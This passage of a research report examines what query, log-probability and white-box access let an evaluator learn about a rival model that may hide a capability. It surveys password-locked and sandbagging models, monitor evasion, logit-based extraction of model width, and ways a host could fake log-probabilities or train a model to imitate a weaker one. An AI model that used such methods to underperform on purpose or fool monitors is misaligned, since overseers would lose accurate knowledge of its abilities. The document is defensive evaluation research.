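This is weaker evidence for white-box access than it appears. The evaluator needs a sample of the inputs that occur in real use and has to know how accurate the probe is, which normally requires examples of the trigger. An evaluator who had such a sample of inputs and could score the model's answers to them could average the harm across those answers instead. This would give the same precision with about 740 samples and no access to the model's internals. The proof also relies on a correction for the probe's mistakes that is not accurate in general, and inspecting the weights fails to reveal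 some backdoors.

### An exact imitation of a weaker model

If a model's capability is hidden behind a password, an evaluator has some chance, however small, of finding it through queries. Mahran proves that behaviour alone cannot reveal a hidden capability when the model exactly imitates a weaker one.

The proof groups the inputs that the weak model cannot tell apart and must therefore answer alike. Suppose the strong model makes every distinction that the weak model makes, and some more. For any input, it can then work out which group the input belongs to and give the weak model's answer. For example, a weak model might recognise three kinds of software flaw and call every other program safe. A strong model that recognises those three and seven more could report only the three and call the rest safe, even when it finds one of the other flaws. The two models would then give the same answer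 to every question, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by asking more questions, choosing questions at random or adapting questions to earlier answers.

Better elicitation does not help if a model exactly imitates a weaker one, because it will answer any prompt as the weaker model would. An evaluator can detect an inexact imitation, but only by asking a question on which the two models' answers visibly differ. Even then, the difference shows only that the model is not the weaker one, and an honest model with an unusual pattern of abilities might give the same answers. Asking the model about its abilities adds little, because tests can refute a false claim to an ability but not a false denial of one.

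Mahran also warns that poor results are an unreliable sign of concealment. A detector that treats every failed test as suspicious will flag models that really are weaker than the evaluator and miss a stronger model that successfully imitates one at the evaluator's level.

The theorem covers only models that carry no memory from one query to the next. The imitation may also be hard to work out, because it would require knowing how the weaker model answers every question, including the ones it gets wrong. A host can approximate the imitation by training its model on a weaker model's answers. The UK AI Security Institute has run an experiment on detecting models trained to underperform.

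An exact imitation is also useless to the host until the host changes the weights to restore the ability. If the host instead keeps a password that unlocks the ability at any time, the imitation fails on inputs that contain the password, and the evaluator is again searching for a rare trigger.

### The case for testing by query

Cen and Alur compare queries with access to a model's training data, training procedure or untrained design. None of those three kinds of access is enough to determine how the finished model will behave, because the same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Queries test the finished model directly, as a crash test does a car. They require no theory of the model's internals, and they let an auditor try situations that have not yet arisen.

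Cen and Alur also argue that the results of a black-box AI audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters could misreport their preferences during an audit. This guarantee holds only if the provider does not alter the system during the test, and Cen and Alur list manipulation as a remaining concern.

Google made a related argument in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. Casper and colleagues quote its claim that there will always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. They call the claim unsubstantiated, but it has some merit. Source code describes how a developer trains and runs a model but does not contain what the model has learned, so an evaluator who read all of it would still have to run the model to find out whether it can hack. The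 argument does not apply to weights, because an evaluator who has them can run every query and do other tests as well.

Whether queries are enough also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a test of whether g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system and g measures how far it breaks a rule. For group fairness, g is the gap between two averages, minus the gap that the rule allows. For a limit η on the worst harm, it is

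g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, over all x in a set S

where ℓ is the harm done by the system's answer to input x. A random sample is a good way to estimate an average. With 400 queries, for instance, an evaluator can usually estimate a success rate to within about five percentage points. A sample is a poor way to find a maximum, because a single question that nobody asked could change the answer. A cap on capability is a rule about a maximum.

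Experiments by Goyal and colleagues show how well queries can work for estimating averages. An auditor estimated the fairness gaps of 1,650 small classifiers. When the auditor's own network was reasonably large, more queries reduced its average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

In Cen and Alur's framework, the burden of proof depends on what the auditor presumes. An auditor who presumes that a system complies has to find a violation, so the provider gains by revealing little. If the auditor presumes a violation, the provider has to supply convincing evidence of compliance. A treaty could therefore presume that each new model exceeds the cap until its host shows otherwise. This would give the host a reason to offer more than query access, but failed queries would be no more informative, because the evaluator would still have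 to rule out success on untried inputs before rejecting the presumption.

### Are hidden triggers realistic?

Srivastava and Mahran both prove worst-case results. Srivastava notes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and real attempts at concealment have often been imperfect. Mahran describes an experiment by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), who studied models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden ability without the password.

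In another experiment that Mahran describes, Li and colleagues (2025) instructed models to underperform and had a monitor read their reasoning and answers. When models did underperform, the monitor missed 2–6% of the attempts if the model had not been told about the monitor, and 16–36% if the model had been told and was trying to hide what it was doing.

Goyal and colleagues also trained detectors to recognise lies by four large language models. Detectors given only the text of the question and reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they had been trained on labelled lies by the same model, which a rival host is unlikely to supply. On kinds of lie not seen in training, the average score was only 0.67, even with full access to the model's internals.

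These results are more reassuring about an ordinary company than about a rival state. A company that sells access to its model usually wants customers to get good results, so it has little reason to hide an ability behind a password. A treaty that caps capability gives the host state a reason to hide one. The host could spend months training the model to conceal the ability, test it against the evaluator's published methods, and withhold the written reasoning that Li and colleagues' monitor relied on. The experiments show that some attempts at concealment fail, but an evaluator who finds nothing cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or hides it well.

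### What well-funded query access can support

Even if the host removes the refusals, filters and query caps, the evaluator still has to pay for the queries. Three million short questions at one cent each would cost $30,000, while three million long hacking tasks at $10 each would cost $30 million.

Using queries alone, an evaluator can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability. The evaluator can also put an upper bound on the model's average success rate over a defined pool of tasks, for the methods tried. If 3 million random queries turn up nothing unusual, the evaluator can be fairly confident that fewer than one in a million queries of that kind would trigger a visible change in behaviour. But this result can't rule out a password that triggers such a change if the evaluator's method of choosing queries would almost never produce it.

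Long query access can also support the narrower claim that misuse by the public would stay below some limit, because the public has only queries too, unless the weights leak. The claim would fail if a password that unlocks a hidden capability leaked, and it does not cover misuse by the host, which would know any password it had trained into the model.

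## What do log-probabilities and logits add?

If a model fails a task 50 times in a row, its success rate might be 3% or one in a billion, and an evaluator who sees only the text cannot tell which. Log-probabilities can often distinguish these cases because they also cover tokens that were not sampled.

Logits and log-probabilities carry almost the same information. The log-probability of token i is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token:

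log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

In the earlier three-token example, the constant was about 2.41. The number of tokens the host reports usually matters more. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial interfaces that returned log-probabilities gave them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000.

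### Scoring a known answer

The probability that a model writes a particular answer a to a question q is the product of its token probabilities, each of which depends on the question and the tokens so far:

P(a | q) = P(a_1 | q) × P(a_2 | q, a_1) × … × P(a_n | q, a_1, …, a_(n−1))

Suppose an evaluator has a correct 40-token solution to a hacking task, and the model gives the solution's tokens an average probability of 0.7 (the geometric mean, or the 40th root of the product). The probability of the whole solution is then 0.7^40, or about 6 in 10 million.

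An evaluator drawing samples would need about 1.6 million attempts on average to see this solution once. Scoring the solution takes only one pass, because the evaluator submits it together with the question and the model computes the probabilities of all 40 tokens at once.

The score is a lower bound on the model's success rate with that prompt. The true rate can be far higher, because it also counts every other correct solution, including the same solution in different words. A low score therefore doesn't show that the success rate is low. Even a tiny lower bound can matter if an attacker can check answers automatically, since 1.6 million attempts of 40 tokens each would cost about $770 at $12 per million tokens.

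Scoring can also reveal latent knowledge, which a model has but rarely expresses. This requires comparing the correct answer with wrong ones. If a plausible but wrong solution of the same length has an average token probability of 0.75, the model is about 16 times more likely to write it than the correct one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct answer scores higher.

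One study tested three small open models on about 1,700 factual questions, measuring what they knew with both token probabilities and a probe trained to recognise correct answers from a model's activations. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the token probabilities did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer first even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples. If an evaluator finds no latent knowledge in the log-probabilities, the model may still have some.

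The individual token probabilities also show where a model goes wrong. A 40-token solution could have the same total probability if 39 tokens were at 0.95 and one was at about 5 in a million. If someone supplied that token, the model could get the other 39 right about 14% of the time. A model trained to refuse may show a similar pattern, with a very low probability for the first words of a helpful answer and much higher probabilities for the rest.

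The arithmetic of long answers may also explain why some "emergent" abilities seemed to appear suddenly as developers built larger models. If the average probability of the correct token rises from 0.7 to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the chance of getting a 40-token answer entirely right rises from almost nothing to 1.5%, 13% and 67%. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the sudden jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and became gradual under smoother measures. In 2024, however, Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's training loss fell below a threshold, even under smoother measures. An evaluator may therefore be able to use log-probabilities to see that a model is approaching a treaty's red line, but not for every ability.

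### What scoring requires

The evaluator needs a correct answer to score, so the method cannot test whether a model would find an attack the evaluator doesn't know. Scoring the answer also reveals it to the host, which runs the model. A state that wanted to know whether a rival's model could find a secret software flaw would have to send the flaw to the rival.

The interface must also score text that the evaluator supplies. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI removed this option from its interface in 2023. After that, the interface gave log-probabilities only for tokens the model generated.

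An evaluator can partly work around this if the interface lets users write the start of the model's reply. For a 40-token solution, the evaluator sends 40 queries, each with one more token of the solution filled in than the last, and looks up the next token's log-probability in the returned list of likely tokens. If the token isn't on the list, the evaluator learns only that it is less likely than the last one shown. Identical queries also return slightly different numbers, because other users' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation, so the evaluator should repeat each query several times and average the results.

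Scoring works best for short answers. A particular 5,000-token solution with an average token probability of 0.95 has a probability of about 10^−111, even if the model nearly always solves the task by writing a different solution. If a model normally reasons in writing before it answers, scoring the answer without that reasoning can also greatly understate what the model can do.

For long tasks, evaluators can get a graded measure without log-probabilities by dividing the task into milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes how Phuong and colleagues (2024) did this with two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. They started each model ten times at the start of each of four milestones, and every attempt failed. Multiplying the estimated chances of passing each milestone gave an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Ten failures at the undivided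 task would have given a limit of about 28% by the same method.

The lower limit depends on stronger assumptions. The prepared starting points may differ from the situations a model reaches by itself. Højmark and colleagues (2024) also found that milestone estimates can understate success on the whole task.

### Estimating rare outputs

An evaluator may be able to recognise a successful answer without having one in advance, but a single sample can miss many such answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

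Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples with a method called importance sampling. They draw k answers from an altered version of the model that complies more often, and then correct for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) Σ_i [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] × h(x_i)

Here p(x_i) is the probability of answer x_i under the original model, q(x_i) is its probability under the altered one, and h(x_i) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If half the altered model's answers are harmful, and each of these is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, then the original model's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method can estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples.

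Angell and colleagues made the altered model by changing activations, which a grey-box evaluator usually cannot do. They note that a different prompt could also make harmful answers more likely. An evaluator could generate answers with such a prompt and then score them under the original prompt, if the interface returns log-probabilities for text the evaluator supplies.

### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

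So far the prompt has been fixed. A model in public use receives far more prompts than any evaluator can try, and a few may be much more effective than the rest at eliciting the behavior being tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small sample of prompts to forecast how effective the best of many prompts will be.

They call the chance that a prompt produces the behaviour in question its elicitation probability, p. For each test prompt they compute the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

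log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast. This is the Gumbel-tail method, named after a distribution that statisticians use for the highest of many random values.

A straight line means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the best prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the best in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. Then −log p has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the best prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the best in 100,000 about 1.7%. The evaluator can forecast these probabilities without having seen the model produce the behaviour.

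Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they scored one known harmful answer or keyword. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked those forecasts against much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts shaped the forecast as well as the best ones. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

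| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000–90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, so the typical forecast of the highest probability was still rough. Underestimates are the worse mistake for an evaluator worried about danger, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

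The method can work without log-probabilities, but it requires sampling many more answers. Jones and colleagues also estimated elicitation probabilities by drawing 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. The average error for the highest probability was only 0.17, though they ran this test on a smaller and easier set of cases.

All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same pool as the test prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* how the forecasts can fail. If a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set, the line describes only the common kinds. The line can also bend beyond the highest test scores. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

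A password that unlocks a hidden ability is an extreme case of a kind of prompt missing from the evaluator's tests. If the model's log-probabilities on every prompt without the password match a weaker model's, no method of extrapolating from them will reveal the ability.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that forecasts about it become more accurate. In two main tests, this training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. Their result also implies that a host could try to train its model in the opposite direction, so that a foreign evaluator's forecasts come out too low.

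### What full outputs reveal about the model's size

Logits also reveal something about the model's design. Just before its last step, a model has a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last step multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

z = Wh

In a toy model with three tokens and a hidden width of one, the logits are a single number h multiplied by a column W. If W is (2, 1, −1), the logits are (6, 3, −3) when h is 3 and (1, 0.5, −0.5) when h is 0.5. Every possible logit vector lies on one line in three-dimensional space. With a width of two, the logit vectors would lie on a plane. With a width of d, they lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions, and in practice almost always exactly d.

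An outsider can therefore find the width by collecting full outputs for different prompts. If the width is 4,096, the first 4,096 outputs will normally be independent, and every later one will be a weighted sum of those. Rounding errors make these sums slightly inexact, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. In this example, the values would drop sharply after the 4,096th. Carlini and colleagues estimated a width of 2,047 for an open model whose true width was 2,048.

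Commercial interfaces did not return full outputs, but several let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. With an interface that shows the top five tokens, an outsider can add a large bias B to four tokens at a time and compare each with the token R that is normally most likely. If y_i and y_R are the log-probabilities returned, then

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

The unknown constant in the log-probabilities cancels out. Repeating this for every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries for each full output. Finding the model's width takes fewer queries, because the number of tokens the outsider needs is only slightly larger than the width.

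Carlini and colleagues used this approach on OpenAI models in 2024, with the company's permission. They found a width of 1,024 for the model ada, for $1, and 2,048 for babbage, for $2. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately arrived at a raw estimate of 4,600 to 4,650 for the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the estimate up.

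An evaluator can infer very little from a model's width about what it can do, and cannot use the width to set a lower or upper bound on capability. Finlayson and colleagues point out that width does not determine the number of weights. Most known models with a width of 4,096 had about 7 billion weights, but a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, could have many more. Width also normally stays the same throughout training, from before the model has learned anything until it is finished, and through any later fine-tuning to hack.

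### Checking that the model has not changed

The outputs are more useful for identifying a model. Finlayson and colleagues found that the subspace containing a model's logits differs between models, and even between checkpoints of the same small model. If the logits change while the subspace stays the same, the host may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheaper test. They repeatedly sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply and compared the average log-probabilities with earlier ones. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Running it hourly for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the cheaper of two methods that examined only the text. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 commercial endpoints, each a particular model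 served by a particular provider. No provider confirmed the details of a change.

A foreign evaluator could record a model's log-probabilities during a test and later check that the deployed model still gives similar ones. Unlike the method in *API-TAIL*, this check does not require the genuine model's weights. But a host could recognise the monitoring queries and return stored log-probabilities, and the evaluator would learn nothing about a second model that the host uses only in private.

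### How a host can alter the numbers

After Carlini and colleagues disclosed their attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Hosts can also change the numbers they return. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of its actual 768 by adding dimensions filled with random noise.

*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that is harder to remove. It stretches the logits without changing their order, then adds noise calculated from the model's hidden state and a secret key. The same prompt always gets the same noise, so an outsider cannot remove it by repeating the query and averaging the results. In tests on the open model Mistral-7B, none of the tested attacks recovered the model's width, and its score on a general knowledge test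 fell only from 57.8% to 56.6%.

The defence hardly affected the test score but substantially changed the model's probabilities. A host could use a similar method to make its model's knowledge look weaker while keeping the model useful. If the host draws tokens from the true probabilities but reports false ones, the evaluator can compare the reported probabilities with how often each token appears. A token with a reported probability of 0.7 should appear in about 700 of 1,000 samples. This check works poorly for rare tokens, because telling one in a million from one in a billion takes millions of samples. If the host also draws tokens from the altered probabilities, the check will find no mismatch, but the model may still be more capable without the alteration.

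The host could also retrain the model. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that in a UK experiment, models trained to underperform defeated accuracy-based tests by imitating weaker models' results. The experiment does not show that they also imitated the weaker models' token probabilities. But a host could use distillation to train the model to match a weaker model's probabilities. If the match were exact, log-probabilities would give the evaluator no more information than the text alone.

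### Who still provides log-probabilities?

Log-probabilities are becoming harder to get from commercial interfaces. Chauvin and colleagues tested endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models from many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Many of these served open-weight models, whose weights an evaluator can obtain anyway.

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, traces the decline among leading closed models up to March 2026.

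| Developer | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Top 20 tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | None for GPT-5; top 5 in some configurations of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 |
| Google | Top 20 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro | None for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro |
| Anthropic | None | None |

Hsiao recommends that people who use language models to grade text ask the model how confident it is, as a substitute for log-probabilities. On recent GPT models, this worked better for grading in some respects. It is a poor substitute in a foreign evaluation, because a host that trains a model to hide an ability can also train it to report low confidence.

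The host has the log-probabilities and logits even if its public interface withholds them, so a treaty could require it to share them with the evaluator. The agreement would need to specify how many tokens the values cover, whether the interface scores text the evaluator supplies, and whether the host may alter the logits before reporting them.

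## Do activations and fine-tuning reveal ability that a model hides?

A host can train a strong model to give the same answers as a weaker one, and perhaps even the same token probabilities. The hidden ability may still be in the weights, so an evaluator who can inspect or change the model's internals has more ways to look for it. Researchers have tried reading the activations with a probe, adding random noise to the weights, and fine-tuning the model on correct answers.

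To test these methods, researchers need models whose hidden ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An experimenter can measure the hidden ability by using the password, then see how much of it other methods recover without the password. Suppose a model solves 20% of coding problems without the password and 60% with it. If fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 56%, it has recovered 90% of the hidden ability.

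### How the methods work

A linear probe is a formula that turns a model's activations into a single score. To build one that detects deception, an evaluator takes these steps:

1. Give the model true and false statements, telling it sometimes to be honest and sometimes to be dishonest, and record the activations from one layer each time.
2. Find a list of numbers w and a constant b that make the score w·a + b high for the dishonest cases and low for the honest ones. Here a is the list of activations, and w·a means multiplying each activation by its partner in w and adding the results.
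3. Run the model on the real test and average the score over the tokens of each answer.
4. Compare that average with the model's scores on ordinary conversation to decide what counts as high.

Grey-box access is enough for this if the host supplies the right activations. But the last step can go wrong, because the evaluator must assume the model is honest in ordinary conversation. If the model is deceptive there too, the baseline for deception is too high, and deception on the test looks normal.

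Noise injection adds a small random number to each weight. The evaluator runs the test, then repeats it with different random numbers and amounts of noise. The evaluator hopes the noise will disrupt whatever makes the model underperform before it damages the ability itself. Tice and colleagues (2024) found that noise sometimes raised the scores of sandbagging models, while it tended to lower the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

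Fine-tuning requires demonstrations, which are worked solutions to problems of the kind the evaluator wants to test. If a is the solution to question q, the training minimises

loss = −log P(a | q)

which is the solution's log-probability with the sign reversed. Each training step makes the solution slightly more likely. The evaluator then tests the model on different problems, because a higher score on the demonstrated ones might only mean that the model has memorised them. Noise and fine-tuning both change the weights, so they require white-box or de facto white-box access.

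### The UK auditing game

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations compared these methods in a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models. The team trained two of them (Cedar and Oak) to underperform on some tests unless given a password. The other three did not sandbag. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained them.

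The tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag hacking exercises. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by 10 or more percentage points on at least one test. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on the hacking exercises. The red team could also give any of its models harmless quirks, to see whether the blue team would mistake the quirks for signs of sandbagging.

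The blue team had the weights from the start, but the rules limited what it could do with them. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 demonstrations. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
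|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have got two or three right on average. The team's probability estimates probably exaggerate its confidence, because to win it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and no more than 50% to every honest one.

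In the first phase, the team relied mostly on prompting the models and reading their answers. It reported that Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed. Yew had the same abilities as a small model the team used as a trusted reference, but the team expected Yew to perform better and mistook its ordinary errors for signs of sandbagging. A foreign evaluator with a fixed idea of how capable a rival's model should be could easily make the same mistake.

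The probes would have been more useful to the team. Their scores were clearly elevated for Cedar across many tests, and later analysis showed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password. But the team had little confidence in the probes, partly because some of the harmless quirks triggered them. The probes also failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The rules made detection by probes easier by forbidding the red team to train its models against methods that use their internals. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training succeeded, and a treaty would not stop a dishonest host from trying it.

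After the game, the researchers also read activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them down into features that each tend to correspond to one concept. In Cedar and Oak they found active features connected with hedging, refusal and programming errors. But the red team had made both from an ordinary model that also had a strongly active refusal feature during the tests, although it refused nothing. An evaluator who saw only the ordinary model might have wrongly accused the host of hiding its ability.

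### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took one correct solution from a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version with the highest test score. This always raised Cedar's score above the one it reached with its password. The team did not have time to train any model on the hacking exercises, so it missed Oak's sandbagging. It also never trained Yew. When the researchers later trained Oak on a single hacking solution, its score rose by about 35 percentage points. One demonstration was therefore enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak.

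Training a model on a demonstration of one skill didn't reliably reveal another. Training Cedar on one science solution also raised its hacking score by 17 points, but Oak's hacking score hardly moved when the researchers trained it on anything other than hacking. An evaluator worried about hacking therefore can't rely on demonstrations of safer skills, because a host could train its model to hide only the ability that a treaty restricts. Training the sandbagging models to stop refusing harmful requests raised none of their scores and lowered most of them.

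The game only roughly measures how much each kind of access helps. In the second phase, the team had more time as well as more methods, and it examined the same five models again, though it had received no feedback on its earlier answers. With one blue team and so few models, the improvement from one correct answer to two could easily be luck. The effect of training on Cedar's and Oak's scores is the more useful result.

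### Restoring an ability without proving that it was hidden

A higher score after training is weak evidence of sandbagging, because training sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on part of the reasoning test. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

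An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do may not need to know why it underperformed. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks before training and 65% of a fresh set afterwards. The model's capability, C, is at least 65%, whether the host hid the ability or nobody had tried to bring it out. The evaluator needs to know the reason only to accuse the host of cheating. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it may be most practical to concentrate on removing underperformance, since this is easier than detecting it. A treaty could apply its cap to the score after fine-tuning, so that an inspector could report a breach without proving bad faith.

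The size of the increase is also a poor measure of how much ability the host was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so training evidently did more than undo the sandbagging.

If training does not raise the score, the evaluator still cannot be sure that the model has no hidden ability. The final game had only two sandbagging models, and the red team made both from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. Even if they were a random sample of all sandbagging models, a method that works on 22% of such models would have a 5% chance of succeeding on both. Including a practice game with simpler models, the study covered ten models. Every test had clear right answers, unlike many of the tasks a government would worry about. The sandbagging was also artificial. A model that held back without being made to might be harder to restore, for example because it could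 perform well whenever it detected that it was in training and hold back again later.

### Do other experiments agree?

Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that one correct demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that require a long answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when each subject had its own password. The UK results on Oak show that an evaluator can't count on this.

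Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models to underperform from the start, instead of altering finished ones. These took two to four times as much data to unlock. None of the experiments covered the case that matters most between rival states, in which a developer tries to hide a model's abilities from auditors and make the model resist fine-tuning.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant kind of locked model. Prompting did not recover its hidden coding ability, but fine-tuning did. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) later applied several methods to four of these models, with more mixed results. Each kind of lock came in two versions, one made from a base model and one from a model trained to follow instructions. The table gives the accuracy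 each method reached.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | More resistant, base | More resistant, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

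On the password-locked models, examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning all the weights. Fine-tuning results varied widely from run to run. The demonstrations came from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which may partly explain why they helped so much less than in the earlier studies. No single method was best on all four models, so an evaluator should try several and keep the highest score.

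The last row of the table is Niyigaba and colleagues' own method, which retrains only selected attention heads (the parts of a layer that draw information from other tokens in the text). They gave four ordinary models the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a reason to answer wrongly, and measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together. Heads that normally worked as a group were less closely linked when the models were underperforming. The method selects the heads that lose the most links to their group. On the locked models, the researchers made the comparison without the password.

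Methods like this require access to the model's internals, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) points out that anyone who has the weights can already bring out hidden ability by fine-tuning. Such methods may be more useful to a foreign evaluator whose host lets it alter activations but not train the model.

Noise looks less promising than it did in 2024. Taylor and colleagues measured its effect with an improvement ratio:

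ξ = highest accuracy at any noise level / accuracy without noise

The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not. A model that scores 40% without noise would therefore reach about 44% if it was sandbagging and about 42% if it was not, a difference that would be very hard to notice in a single audit. Noise works better on some models that have only been told to underperform. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, it raised the general-knowledge score of one such model, Qwen3-32B, from 27% to 56%, but slightly lowered the score of another, GPT-OSS-20B. A host that wanted to hide an ability for years would be more likely to train its model to underperform than to instruct it to.

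### Fine-tuning as a test of what prompts might achieve

An evaluator may also want to know whether someone will later find a prompt that brings out a suppressed ability. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing a model's internals could give a cautious answer. They compared this approach to designing a building to carry several times its expected load.

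Researchers took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, each trained to remove its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology, and tried to recover that knowledge. They used five methods that search for effective prompts and six that change activations or weights. The original model answered 70% of a set of biology questions correctly. The most effective removal method reduced this to 26%, about the score from guessing. The best prompt search then raised the score only to 28%, but the best method that changed activations or weights raised it to 66%.

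On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed another prompt attack, which it kept secret from the rest of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. The training used no more than 16 steps and 128 examples. One forgetting method mostly withstood fine-tuning, but the models it produced could barely write fluent text.

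The score after fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable estimate of the most that prompts might achieve, including prompts nobody has found yet. This helps evaluators judge what the public could do with a model it can only query. The estimate can be too low, as it was for five of the 65 models when tested with the UK attack. All 65 also came from one small model. Because the training runs were short, the results do not show what a host could achieve by training its own model at length.

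### Estimating very rare outputs

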